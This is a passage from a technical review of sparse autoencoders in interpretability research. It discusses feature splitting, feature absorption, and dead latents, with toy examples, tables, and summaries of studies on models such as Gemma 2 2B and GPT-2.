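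Of the three latents, one fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two promote nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent makes another digit much less likely, because the tokenizer would have merged two neighboring digits into one token. The third latent looked arbitrary until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The examples that activate it most strongly contain stretches that decode to readable text, unlike those for the other two latents.

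These splits follow real distinctions in the data, and at least the digit split helps to predict the next token. Researchers disagree about the letter P. Narrow dictionaries have a latent that fires whenever the token "P" begins a word, as in "pattern", while wider ones have many P latents, each for a different context. Bricken and colleagues consider the wider dictionaries more accurate, because these latents promote different continuations. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite the same latents as undesirable splitting, which takes up room in the dictionary without explaining anything more.

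It helps to know what the training objective would do if the model made no such distinctions at all.

### A third latent for two features

Ayonrinde and colleagues study this with a toy model of two features, A and B, that are either present or absent. Suppose their directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and each feature is present on 10% of inputs, with value 1. Two latents, one per feature, reconstruct every input exactly.

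Suppose the dictionary also has a third latent for "A and B", which points halfway between the two directions. When both features are present, it fires alone with value √2, and the original latents fire only when their feature appears without the other. Reconstruction is still exact, but for an input with both features, L0 falls from 2 to 1 and L1 falls from 2 to √2 (about 1.41). A TopK encoder frees one of its k places, which it can use to reduce the error elsewhere. All three objectives therefore favor the extra latent, even though the data contain only two features.

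Description length rewards it only some of the time. The table gives averages per input, with the bits calculated as the sum of the latents' separate entropies:

| A and B coincide on | Latents | L0 | L1 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 2 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.938 |
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 3 | 0.19 | 0.194 | 0.954 |
| 5% of inputs | 2 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.938 |
| 5% of inputs | 3 | 0.15 | 0.171 | 0.859 |

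If A and B are independent, adding a third latent for inputs where both occur lowers L0 but lengthens the code, so minimizing description length would mean keeping two latents. If A and B occur together on 5% of inputs, the third latent shortens the code by 0.079 bits per input. At 768 dimensions and 8 bits each, this saving would offset the bits needed to send the new latent's direction after about 78,000 inputs. The two codes are equally long when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, which is one in four occurrences of A.

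When the split gives a shorter code, it shows that A and B are correlated in the data, which could be true whether or not the model treats "A and B" as a concept of its own. Both dictionaries record the same facts, namely whether A is present and whether B is. In the 5% case, a code that described all the latents jointly would need 0.848 bits with either dictionary. Describing the latents separately adds 0.090 bits for the two correlated latents but only 0.012 bits for the three exclusive ones, which is why the split's code is shorter.

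### When the features vary in size

The comparison assumes that A and B have the same ratio of sizes whenever they occur together. Suppose instead that A has value 1 and B has value 2, so the activation vector is (1, 2). The combined latent alone can get no closer than (1.5, 1.5), with a squared error of 0.5. An exact reconstruction also requires B's latent to fire, with value 1.

L0 is then 2 with or without the combined latent, so the latent doesn't improve the L0 or TopK objective on this input. L1 still falls from 3 to 2.41. An L1 penalty therefore favors combinations under weaker conditions than an L0 penalty, at least if the encoder can find the best values. The alternative is to add another latent for the ratio 1:2, and more for other ratios, which is further splitting.

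The bit count also depends on whether features vary in size. The features in the table are only present or absent, so their values take no bits. Suppose instead that their sizes vary but are always equal when both features are present, and that each value takes 7 bits. In the independent case, the combined latent then saves one value on 1% of inputs, or 0.07 bits per input, which is more than the 0.016 bits it adds. Description length can therefore favor the split even when features occur independently.

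### Till's argument that SAEs invent combinations

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argues from this incentive that much of the splitting in trained dictionaries comes from the SAE and not the model. The combined latent also has to be something an encoder can compute. If x_A and x_B are the vector's components along the two directions, these three encoder outputs are each nonzero in only one case:

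- A alone: ReLU(x_A − x_B)
- B alone: ReLU(x_B − x_A)
- both: √2 ReLU(x_A + x_B − 1)

A single linear layer with a ReLU is therefore enough, as long as the features have values close to 1. A commenter on Till's post describes a toy SAE, trained on data with known features, in which no latent matched a single feature.

Combinations can also keep rare features out of the dictionary. Suppose the dictionary has room for three latents, and a third feature, C, is perpendicular to A and B and also has value 1. With an L1 penalty and λ = 0.2, a latent for "A and B" lowers the loss by 0.107 each time the two coincide, while a latent for C lowers it by 0.81 each time C is present. If A and B coincide more than about 7.6 times as often as C appears, using the third latent for the combination gives a lower loss, and C is left without a latent.

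Reducing λ to 0.02 raises that ratio to about 84, which protects C better. But Till points out that a weaker penalty also puts less pressure on each latent to represent one thing, and doubts that any value of λ solves both problems. A wider dictionary has room for C, but if the ratio of A to B varies, the extra latents may represent more combinations of A and B before any represents C. A narrower dictionary doesn't solve the problem either, because too few latents lead to feature hedging.

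Till uses the argument to reinterpret some of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries. These have one latent for "the" in mathematical prose and another for "the" in physics writing. Wider dictionaries split the mathematical latent further, with one latent for topology and abstract algebra and another for complex analysis. Perhaps the model has separate features for the word "the", for mathematical prose and for physics writing, and the SAE has learned their common combinations. This would explain why split latents point in similar directions. If the three features have perpendicular directions of equal length, "the" plus mathematics and "the" plus physics have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because both contain the direction for "the".

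Bricken and colleagues proposed a different explanation for the same clusters. They conjectured that the model has a very large set of specific features, with similar ones packed close together, and that a narrow dictionary summarizes them. On this view, wider dictionaries get closer to the model's own features, whereas on Till's view they get further away because they replace broad features with combinations of those features.

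The latents' effects on the model's predictions don't show whether a narrow latent represents a feature of its own or a combination of features. The general latent for "the" in mathematical prose promotes words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier". But in a one-layer model, the activations that the SAE reconstructs affect the output scores almost linearly. If a latent merely added a direction for "the" to a direction for machine learning, its effect would be roughly the sum of theirs and could look just as specific. The digit latent for base64 could also be such a sum. The distinctions are real and affect the predictions, but the model may make them by combining a few features.

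Bricken and colleagues found that latents in one dictionary can both split and merge to form those of a wider one, so the relationship between the two dictionaries isn't a simple tree.

Till proposed a penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder directions. If split latents are only combinations of parts, discouraging overlap should recover those parts with little harm to reconstruction. One reader tried this on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828, and L0 rose from about 17 to 18. The small drop in reconstruction is encouraging for Till's view, but the reader did not report whether the new latents were the missing parts. The penalty would also push apart any features that the model stores in similar directions, so perpendicular latents wouldn't prove that the model's features are perpendicular.

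### The limit of one latent per ray

Dorrell works out how far splitting would go under an L1 penalty if the dictionary could be arbitrarily wide and the encoder could compute any values. Suppose a dictionary reconstructs an activation vector with two latents that point in different directions. Laid end to end, their contributions form a path from the decoder's offset c to the reconstruction. Since the directions have length 1, the L1 norm is the length of this path. A single latent pointing straight from c to the reconstruction gives the same error with a lower L1 norm, because the straight path is shorter.

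With unlimited width, the best dictionary has at most one active latent per input. Two inputs can share a latent only if they lie on the same ray from c, so the dictionary needs one latent for each ray that contains data. Splitting latents further does not help.

For the objective ‖x − x̂‖² + λL1, where λ is the penalty rate, soft thresholding implies that inputs within λ/2 of c are best left without an active latent. Dorrell also derives a test for when to stop adding latents. If any reconstruction misses its input by more than λ/2, another latent can lower the loss. If none does and the dictionary is locally optimal, no dictionary of any width has a lower loss. A higher λ therefore stops the splitting sooner by leaving a larger region around c without latents.

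Outside that region, λ doesn't prevent broad latents from splitting, but the gain from each split shrinks quickly. Take an input at distance 1 from c, with λ = 0.2. If the nearest latent points 10° away from the input, replacing it with a perfectly aligned one would lower the loss on this input by 0.027. At 1°, the gain is only 0.0003. A real dictionary has a fixed width and finite training, so splitting will usually stop long before it reaches the limit.

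All the rays start at the offset c. When λ is close to zero, the best c is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a two-dimensional cross. The offset settled at the centre of the cross, and only four latents ever fired, one for each arm.

Splitting ends early in this example because the data lie on only four rays. Activation vectors from a language model vary in hundreds of directions, so almost every one is likely to lie on its own ray. The limit is then close to one latent per input. A full count of description length rules out this useless dictionary because it includes the bits for the decoder. An L0 penalty leads to the same limit, except that it leaves inputs within √λ of c without a latent.

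This result makes split latents weaker evidence about the model's features. The argument does not depend on what those features are, so a wide enough dictionary would split whatever the network represents. Dorrell makes the same point about hierarchies. If an SAE has latents for digits and letters in base64 but none for base64 in general, it does not follow that the network lacks a general base64 feature.

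An ordinary encoder makes this limit hard to reach. When a reader of Till's post suggested that an infinitely wide SAE could be perfectly sparse, Till replied that latents would also fire for nearby directions unless all inputs had the same magnitude. For example, a latent that fires when its reading exceeds 0.9 will fire for an input of length 1 along its direction and for an input of length 2 at 60° to it, because both give a reading of 1. Dorrell's theory leaves this problem out, so it describes the pressure from the objective rather than the dictionary an SAE will actually learn.

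### Splits that reflect no distinction in the model

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) shows how two quite different dictionaries can describe the same computation. It uses sentences like the earlier one about Alice and Bob, in which "Alice" appears twice and the model should predict "Bob". The relevant facts are the name to predict, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

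One dictionary has an entry for each fact, so three entries are active on each sentence. Another has a separate entry for each name in each position. For example, its entry for "Bob is the answer and comes second" is the first dictionary's entry for Bob as the answer plus half of its entry for that word order. The entry for Alice contains the other half, so these two entries add up to exactly the same vector as the first dictionary's three, with an L0 of 2 instead of 3.

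Both kinds of dictionary gave almost the same reconstructions when fitted to real activations. Either can also be used to edit the order of the names, by replacing one entry in the dictionary that represents position separately or two in the one that splits each name by position. A sparsity penalty would favor the dictionary that splits each name, even if the model stores position separately.

The researchers built these dictionaries from known facts about each sentence. The split was much worse in SAEs trained on GPT-2 small for the same task, according to Shi and colleagues' review of this work. These SAEs spread the order of the names, which has only two possible values, over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning, and the sets hardly overlapped. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents play different causal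 roles in the model.

The same researchers built a simpler example from two round clouds of random points (Gaussian distributions) in 100 dimensions. By design, the data have two features, one for each cloud. Yet a dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower total of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two latents, at every penalty weight they tried up to about 7.

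The example is less clear-cut than the case of A and B, because the points in each cloud also vary in directions that two latents cannot reconstruct. Some of the larger dictionary's advantage probably comes from fitting this variation. But real activations also contain such variation, and an SAE has no information about which part of it the model uses.

Decomposing a model's weights instead of its activations seems to avoid feature splitting. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes weight matrices into simple pieces, trained so that only a few are needed on each input. It compares this method with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

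As the transcoders grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number that ever fired on a large sample grew roughly in proportion. The weight decomposition used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces at all four sizes tested, although the largest offered eight times as many as the smallest. Its sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same. A separate geometric check by Bushnaq and colleagues indicated that the wider transcoders were splitting old features rather than finding new ones, which could also have increased the number of latents that fired.

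The difference comes from how each method treats the parts it isn't using. An inactive latent contributes exactly zero, so an SAE or transcoder can have any number of narrow latents without interference between them. In the weight decomposition, the model must still work when any combination of the unneeded pieces is left on. Suppose ten near-copies of one piece replace the original, and the decomposition marks only one as needed on each input. The other nine respond to almost the same signal, so training penalises the split because leaving them on would make the output about ten times too large.

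Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed, including toy models with known mechanisms, but all of these models were small. A stable count also doesn't prove that the pieces are the right ones. It does show that training for few active parts doesn't always lead to unlimited splitting, since the weight decomposition is trained that way too.

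## Feature absorption: general latents that stop firing on special cases

When a broad latent splits, the narrower latents that replace it can still have accurate labels. Absorption is harder to notice because the broad latent remains and its strongest examples all fit its label, but it doesn't fire on some inputs that fit the label equally well. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named and measured this problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024), which appeared at NeurIPS in 2025.

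They studied spelling, where the correct answer is always known. They showed Gemma 2 2B the first letters of a few words, then asked it for the first letter of another word, such as "dog". For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that learns from labelled examples and bases its answer on a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries. They then looked for the Gemma Scope latent whose encoder weights best matched the probe's weights.

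Most letters had one or two latents that clearly matched, but no SAE identified first letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with a low L0, the matching latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. In SAEs with a high L0, the opposite was true.

### The latent that misses "short"

In one layer-3 SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 fires on most tokens beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

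Latent 1085 also carries the missing information about the letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

Chanin and colleagues checked that this affects the model's output by setting latents to zero, one at a time. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 reduced this difference by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After they removed the S probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence of absorption, but only for one latent in one dictionary.

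### Measuring how often it happens

The measurement has to separate absorption from harmless splitting. One SAE, for instance, has a latent for tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for those beginning with a capital "L", and together they cover the letter well. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained probes on the best latent for each letter, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as one of the letter's main latents. They then took three steps:

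1. Find tokens that the ordinary probe classifies correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fires.
2. Estimate how much zeroing each active latent would reduce the model's score for the right letter.
3. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the ordinary probe classifies correctly.

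Every SAE they tested showed absorption. Most were Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, but the researchers also trained some of their own, using both L1 and TopK for Llama 3.2 1B and only L1 for Qwen2 0.5B. The absorption rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, averaging up to about 0.35, and had no obvious pattern across layers. The effect of width makes sense, since a latent for "short" can't absorb anything until the dictionary is wide enough to include one.

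These rates could be too low, because the method misses tokens on which several latents share the absorption or the main latent fires weakly. The rates also depend on three thresholds that the researchers set by hand. Chanin and colleagues say a range of thresholds would work about equally well, but Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has estimated the rate of false positives.

The method also stops working at around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so editing the word's activation vector has little effect. Measuring how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes would work at any layer, but would not show that the model uses the contribution.

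### Why a hierarchy makes absorption pay

Two features form a hierarchy if one, the child, is present only when the other, the parent, is also present. For example, the feature for the word "short" is a child of the feature for "begins with S". Chanin and colleagues trained an L1 SAE with four latents on four synthetic features with perpendicular directions. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature was made a child of another, the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's latent pointed along the sum of the two directions. The two features outside the hierarchy were unaffected.

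To see why, suppose the parent and child have perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂ of length 1, and each has value 1 when present. The possible inputs are 0, f₁ and f₁ + f₂. A faithful dictionary has one latent along each direction. In an absorbed dictionary, the first latent fires only when the parent appears without the child. The second latent points halfway between f₁ and f₂ and alone represents f₁ + f₂, with value √2. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly.

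When both features are present, absorption improves sparsity as much as merging two latents does, whether the objective uses L1, L0 or TopK. But merging independent features requires a third latent, because each feature still needs its own latent for inputs where it appears alone. Absorption needs no extra latent because a child feature never appears without its parent.

Absorption can lower L1 even when the parent and child features differ in strength. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) models absorption with a parent whose value is always c times the child's. If the child's value is 1, absorption lowers L1 from 1 + c to √(1 + c²) for any positive c.

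Partial absorption also reduces the L1 penalty. Suppose the child's latent takes over a share α of the parent's contribution. The parent's latent then has value 1 − α, the child's has value √(1 + α²), and their sum falls steadily from 2 at α = 0 to 1.62 at α = ½ and 1.41 at α = 1. L0 stays at 2 until the parent's latent reaches zero, so absorption helps under an L0 penalty or a TopK limit only when it is complete.

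Absorption also occurs in SAEs trained without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on 12 synthetic features, one of them a child of another, and found clear absorption. The choice of k may have contributed. Each input contained 2.14 features on average, but k was 2, so a faithful dictionary would have needed slightly more active latents than k allowed. Absorption reduces the average number needed to 1.90.

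When a parent's strength varies, absorption is often incomplete, because a single latent can't adjust the parent and child separately. In another of their experiments, the parent's latent had a value of 1.00 when the parent appeared alone. When the child was also present, the parent's latent only made a small correction to the child's, with a value of 0.22, or zero if the parent was somewhat weaker than usual.

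### Counting bits for a parent and child

One might expect description length to discourage absorption, since it sometimes discourages splitting. Ayonrinde and colleagues give formulas for a parent and child that are either present or absent, such as "animal" and "bird". The table applies these formulas to a hypothetical case, not taken from their paper, in which the parent is present on 10% of inputs and the child on 2%.

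| Dictionary and code | L0 | L1 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful latents, coded separately | 0.12 | 0.120 | 0.610 |
| Absorbed latents, coded separately | 0.10 | 0.108 | 0.544 |
| Faithful latents, child sent only when the parent is on | 0.12 | 0.120 | 0.541 |

If the sender codes each latent separately, absorption shortens the description by 11%. Description length therefore favors absorption here, as L0 and L1 do. Absorption also shortens the description for any other parent feature present on at most half of the inputs, because the parent's latent fires less often and so takes fewer bits to encode.

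The faithful dictionary needs more bits because coding each latent separately repeats information. When the parent is off, the receiver can already infer that the child is off, but the sender reports it anyway. If the sender describes the child only when the parent is on, the faithful dictionary takes 0.541 bits, slightly fewer than the absorbed one. To use this code, the sender and receiver must both know which latent is the parent of which, and the usual sum of separate entropies doesn't use that information.

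Even this advantage holds only if we ignore the latents' values. Suppose the features vary in size but always in proportion to each other, and each value takes 7 bits. Values then add 0.84 bits per input for the faithful dictionary and 0.70 for the absorbed one, so the absorbed dictionary gives a clearly shorter description overall. Reversing this result would require a code that also uses the fact that the parent's value determines the child's.

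### A condition that hierarchies fail

Dorrell shows that under an L1 penalty, a faithful parent and child are not even a local optimum, meaning that an arbitrarily small change can improve on them. The proof uses a condition that every pair of latents must meet. Let θ be the angle between the directions of latents 1 and 2, and let m₂ be latent 2's average value over all inputs. Then on the inputs where latent 1 is off,

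the number 1 − cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of z₂/m₂.

With more latents, the condition applies to lists of numbers, one number per latent. The required list must lie in the convex hull of the observed lists, which is the smallest region that contains them and every line segment between any two points in the region. For a pair of latents, the hull is an interval.

Let latent 1 be the parent's and latent 2 the child's. Whenever the parent is off, the child is off too, so the interval contains only 0. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the pair is unstable unless both latents have the same direction.

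The small change that improves such a pair is the start of absorption. It tilts the child's direction slightly toward the parent's and reduces the parent's latent to match whenever the child fires. For a tilt of size ε, the reconstruction stays the same and L1 falls by about ε(1 − cos θ) on those inputs. This works because the parent's latent is always active when the child's is, so its activation can always be reduced. Once absorption is complete, the two latents never fire together, and the pair meets the condition.

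If the child sometimes appears alone at a normal strength, the faithful pair also meets the condition, but the condition is necessary for an optimum, not sufficient. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on a child that appeared without its parent 5% of the time, and the parent's latent still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present. A tilt of size ε adds an error of about ε² when the child is alone but lowers the loss in proportion to ε when both are present, so a small tilt reduces the total loss.

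Dorrell tested the condition on an L1 SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, or about 14 million pairs. This agrees with the theory, but the test is easy to pass because a pair can pass if one latent fires without its supposed parent on even one input.

The same SAE did violate the condition on German and French Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, a latent for French loan words fires so often that it is active whenever a latent for words such as "as" and "like" fires. So latents that are separate on the training data can form a hierarchy on other data.

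### What the other proofs establish

Chanin and colleagues were the first to prove that absorption lowers the loss. They considered a family of dictionaries ranging from faithful to fully absorbed and showed that L1 falls steadily as absorption increases. In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues note that this does not establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs, because the proof compares dictionaries only within that family. The proof also assumes perpendicular directions, values of exactly 1 and no offsets, and it lets the child's direction grow longer than 1. Allowing the longer direction exaggerates the benefit, since L1 falls from 2 to 1 in the proof but only to 1.41 if directions have length 1.

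*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar lemma with directions of fixed length. It shows that L1 always favors more absorption, and that TopK favors full absorption over none. The paper attributes absorption to objectives that score each input separately. On an input that contains "short", such an objective cannot take into account the latent that represents the letter S on other inputs.

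In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) look for a cause of absorption in reconstruction alone. Their theorem concerns partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower the loss as long as each latent keeps responding to the same features. In their simplest example, one latent responds to two perpendicular features and points halfway between them, while a second latent is dead. This is a partial minimum, even though each feature has a squared error of 0.5.

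By the theorem, such a point exists for every division of features among latents that an encoder can produce, provided at least one latent gets two or more features. For a hierarchy, Tang and colleagues prove that if an encoder can give all the dog breeds to one latent, it can also give one breed, such as the border collie, its own latent and leave the rest to the first. Training could therefore stall at an arrangement with absorption.

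But the general "dog" latent also responds to several breeds, so by the same theorem it has a partial minimum too. The theorem gives no reason to expect absorption more often than the faithful arrangement. It also uses an approximate loss that counts only inputs with a single feature present, so it omits inputs where parent and child occur together, which are the ones where absorption reduces the number of active latents. And changing the encoder and decoder together may still lower the loss at a partial minimum. The sparsity explanation is more convincing because it predicts which latent will stop firing and on which inputs.

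### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is designed to remove the incentive for absorption by making general latents useful without the specific ones. Its latents are ordered and form several nested dictionaries, which are trained at once. In the version that Jin and colleagues tested, the smallest dictionary contains the first 2,048 latents, and the larger ones contain the first 8,192, the first 16,384, the first 32,768 and all 65,536. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activation vector by itself, and training minimises their combined error.

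Suppose that in the earlier example, the inner dictionary contains only the parent's latent and the full dictionary contains both. When both features are present, the inner dictionary has a squared error of 1 if the parent's latent fires, because the child is missing, and 2 if the parent's latent has been absorbed and does not fire. Absorption saves only λ in L0 penalty, and λ must be below 1, since otherwise firing a latent of value 1 would not reduce the loss. Absorption therefore increases the total loss. This only works if the parent's latent belongs to a smaller dictionary than the child's. If both first appear in the same dictionary, the L0 penalty still favors absorption.

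Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) proposed the method for language models in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* and reported that absorption fell from 0.49 to 0.05. In the tests by Jin and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs also had the lowest absorption of any method, but only their reconstructions noticeably harmed the model's predictions.

The inner dictionaries reintroduce another fault, feature hedging, because they have too few latents to represent all the features. In the example with frequencies of 10% and 2%, the inner dictionary can lower its average error from 0.020 to 0.015 by tilting its one latent about 13° toward the child. The full dictionary's loss opposes this tilt, so the final tilt should be smaller, but the parent's latent may still include some of the child's direction.

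Low absorption is also weaker evidence about the model than it may seem. Shi and colleagues observe that the nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance, so finding general and specific latents does not show that the model uses that hierarchy.

### Other remedies and their costs

Absorption makes the child's decoder direction resemble the parent's, so another option is to penalise cosine similarity between decoder directions. OrtSAE, one of the methods Jin and colleagues compared, takes this approach, which is similar to what Till proposed for splitting.

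Their own method, C²R, adds a penalty computed over a whole batch. For each latent, it takes the square root of the sum of the latent's squared values across the batch. It adds this number to the same number for the latent with the most similar direction, then multiplies the total by the square of the two latents' cosine similarity, or by zero if the similarity is negative.

Take a batch of 100 inputs, with the parent on 10 of them and the child on 2 of those. Here α is again the share of the parent's contribution that the child's latent has taken over:

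| α | Total L1 | Sum of the two square roots | C²R penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (faithful) | 12.00 | 4.58 | 0 |
| ⅓ | 11.44 | 4.47 | 0.45 |
| 1 (fully absorbed) | 10.83 | 4.83 | 2.41 |

L1 is lowest at full absorption. The sum of square roots is lower for the faithful dictionary than for the fully absorbed one, but it is lowest at α = ⅓, so by itself it would encourage partial absorption. In this example, multiplying by the squared similarity solves the problem, because the penalty is then zero for perpendicular directions and rises with α. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is conditional, and report that the condition held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs in their trained SAEs.

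On Gemma 2 2B, adding C²R to a BatchTopK SAE reduced absorption more than OrtSAE did, without making reconstruction worse. Doubling the penalty's strength from the chosen setting began to harm reconstruction, as did applying the penalty to all pairs of latents or removing the weighting by similarity. Like Till's penalty, C²R may push apart features that the model stores in similar directions, a risk that Jin and colleagues mention.

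Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which pulls some latents toward known directions, such as the average activation vector for each labelled class of image. With anchoring, a BatchTopK SAE trained on synthetic data recovered 89.4% of the remaining features, up from 84.8%. They did not measure absorption, and the method needs labels for some of the concepts that an SAE is supposed to discover.

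Chanin and colleagues suggest that it may also be possible to let absorption happen and use it to find hierarchies. In their toy models, absorption gave the parent's encoder weights a negative component along the child's direction, and the child's decoder direction a positive component along the parent's. Searching a trained dictionary for pairs with this pattern might show which latents fail to fire on some cases and which latents fire instead, although they caution that the pattern could have other causes.

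## Dead latents: dictionary entries that never fire

A dead latent takes up a place in the dictionary without contributing to any reconstruction. Wide dictionaries can have many of them. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were alive.

### How long a latent must stay silent

No finite sample can prove that a latent never fires, so researchers pick a cutoff. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing, and MacMillan and Ouellette use 5 million activation vectors for their weather model. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies SAEs to text embeddings used in medical search, counts a latent as dead if it never fires on any of the training data.

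A sample that is too small makes rare latents look dead. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the number of latents counted as dead levels off near 100,000 examples across several kinds of model. But their standard dictionary has 8,192 latents with 64 active, so the average latent fires about once in 128 inputs. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2 million latents with 32 active, whose average latent fires about once in 65,000 tokens. Even if every latent fired at that rate, about a fifth of them would be silent on 100,000 tokens by chance, so the sample has to grow with the dictionary.

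Longer cutoffs don't remove the problem entirely. In *SynthSAEBench*'s synthetic tests, latents flagged as dead during training still fired occasionally, but far too rarely for the cutoff to detect.

### How each rule silences latents

Training on reconstruction error adjusts a latent's weights only on inputs where the latent fires. A latent that does not fire on any input therefore stops learning, and it can recover only if something else changes.

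An L1 penalty can push a latent into this state. If r is the leftover error x − x̂ and d is the latent's direction, the slope of the loss with respect to the latent's value is λ − 2(d·r). With λ = 0.2, training lowers the value whenever d·r is below 0.1, which is common early on, when most directions are still nearly random. Part of the change goes into the latent's offset, which lowers its pre-ReLU values on every other input. Once these are all below zero, the ReLU passes no gradient. Simon and colleagues trained an L1 SAE on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. No latents were dead at the start, but at the highest of four penalties, about 80% died during training.

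*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) attributes dead latents to the sparsity penalty, which pushes activations toward zero. The penalty alone is lowest when every latent is zero.

Under TopK, a latent can have a positive score on many inputs and still never fire if k others score higher on each of them. Most TopK encoders also apply a ReLU, so a latent can die by having only negative scores.

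In a JumpReLU SAE, a latent's threshold can rise above its highest pre-activation. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the highest pre-activation is 0.49, and the bandwidth is 0.001, the value used in *Gemma Scope*. The latent never fires, so its encoder weights get no gradient. The threshold gets no gradient either, because no pre-activation falls within half the bandwidth, 0.0005, of it.

The optimiser can also kill latents that fire rarely. Adam, the usual choice, bases each update on running averages of past gradients, and these averages go out of date while a latent is silent. When the latent next fires, the update can be large enough to silence it again. Simon and colleagues cite earlier work that substantially reduced the number of latents that died this way by updating the averages only for latents with a nonzero gradient.

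### Latents that are dead before training starts

Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on many models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. In the worst cases, most of the dead latents had been dead from the start, although the researchers had expected to find that something went wrong during training.

Some latents are dead at initialization because a few dimensions of the activation vector hold large, nearly constant values on every input. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a latent's random starting weight on the large dimension is 0.01, that dimension raises its pre-activation by about 10 on every input, while a weight of −0.01 lowers it by about 10. The other dimensions typically change the pre-activation by only about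 1, so it is always positive for the first latent and never positive for the second.

More generally, let μ be the average activation vector and w a latent's encoder weights, with length 1. Before training, the pre-activation is

w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first part is the same for every input. Simon and colleagues measure its importance with γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. (This γ has nothing to do with the shrinkage measure used for Gated SAEs.) In n dimensions, the fixed part has a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√n across latents, and the varying part has one of about ‖σ‖/√n across inputs. The largest of 100,000 normally distributed values is about 4.26 standard deviations above the mean. A latent therefore never rises above zero if its fixed part is below −4.26‖σ‖/√n, and the share of latents for which this is true is

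Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ(t) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below t standard deviations. TopK sets a higher bar. When γ is large, nearly the same latents win on every input, and with 64 places for 8,192 latents, the cutoff is about 2.42 standard deviations of the fixed part above zero. The share that never fires is then about Φ(2.42 − 4.26/γ).

| γ | Never above zero | Never among the top 64 of 8,192 |
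|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99% |

AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, and 98% of its latents were indeed dead at the start. Simon and colleagues tested the prediction on 454 layers from language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for latents with only negative pre-activations and 0.89 for those that TopK never selected. The formula predicts too many deaths in some protein models, where a few extreme inputs activate latents that normally distributed data would not.

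### Why training is slow to revive them

Latents that are dead only because others outcompete them recover fairly quickly. The dominant latents first learn to reconstruct the average vector, and then their activations fall, which lets other latents fire. In synthetic data with γ = 20, recovery took about 200,000 training steps.

Latents with only negative pre-activations can recover only after the decoder's offset c, which the encoder subtracts from every input, moves toward μ. When Simon and colleagues froze the offset, these latents never recovered, while the others recovered almost as before. This is good evidence that the offset limits recovery of the first group. The offset moves slowly because the live latents reconstruct μ first and leave little error to move it. At γ = 20, it had covered about 90% of the distance to μ after 2 million steps. At γ of 30 or more, it had covered only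 50–70%, and 75–90% of the latents were still dead.

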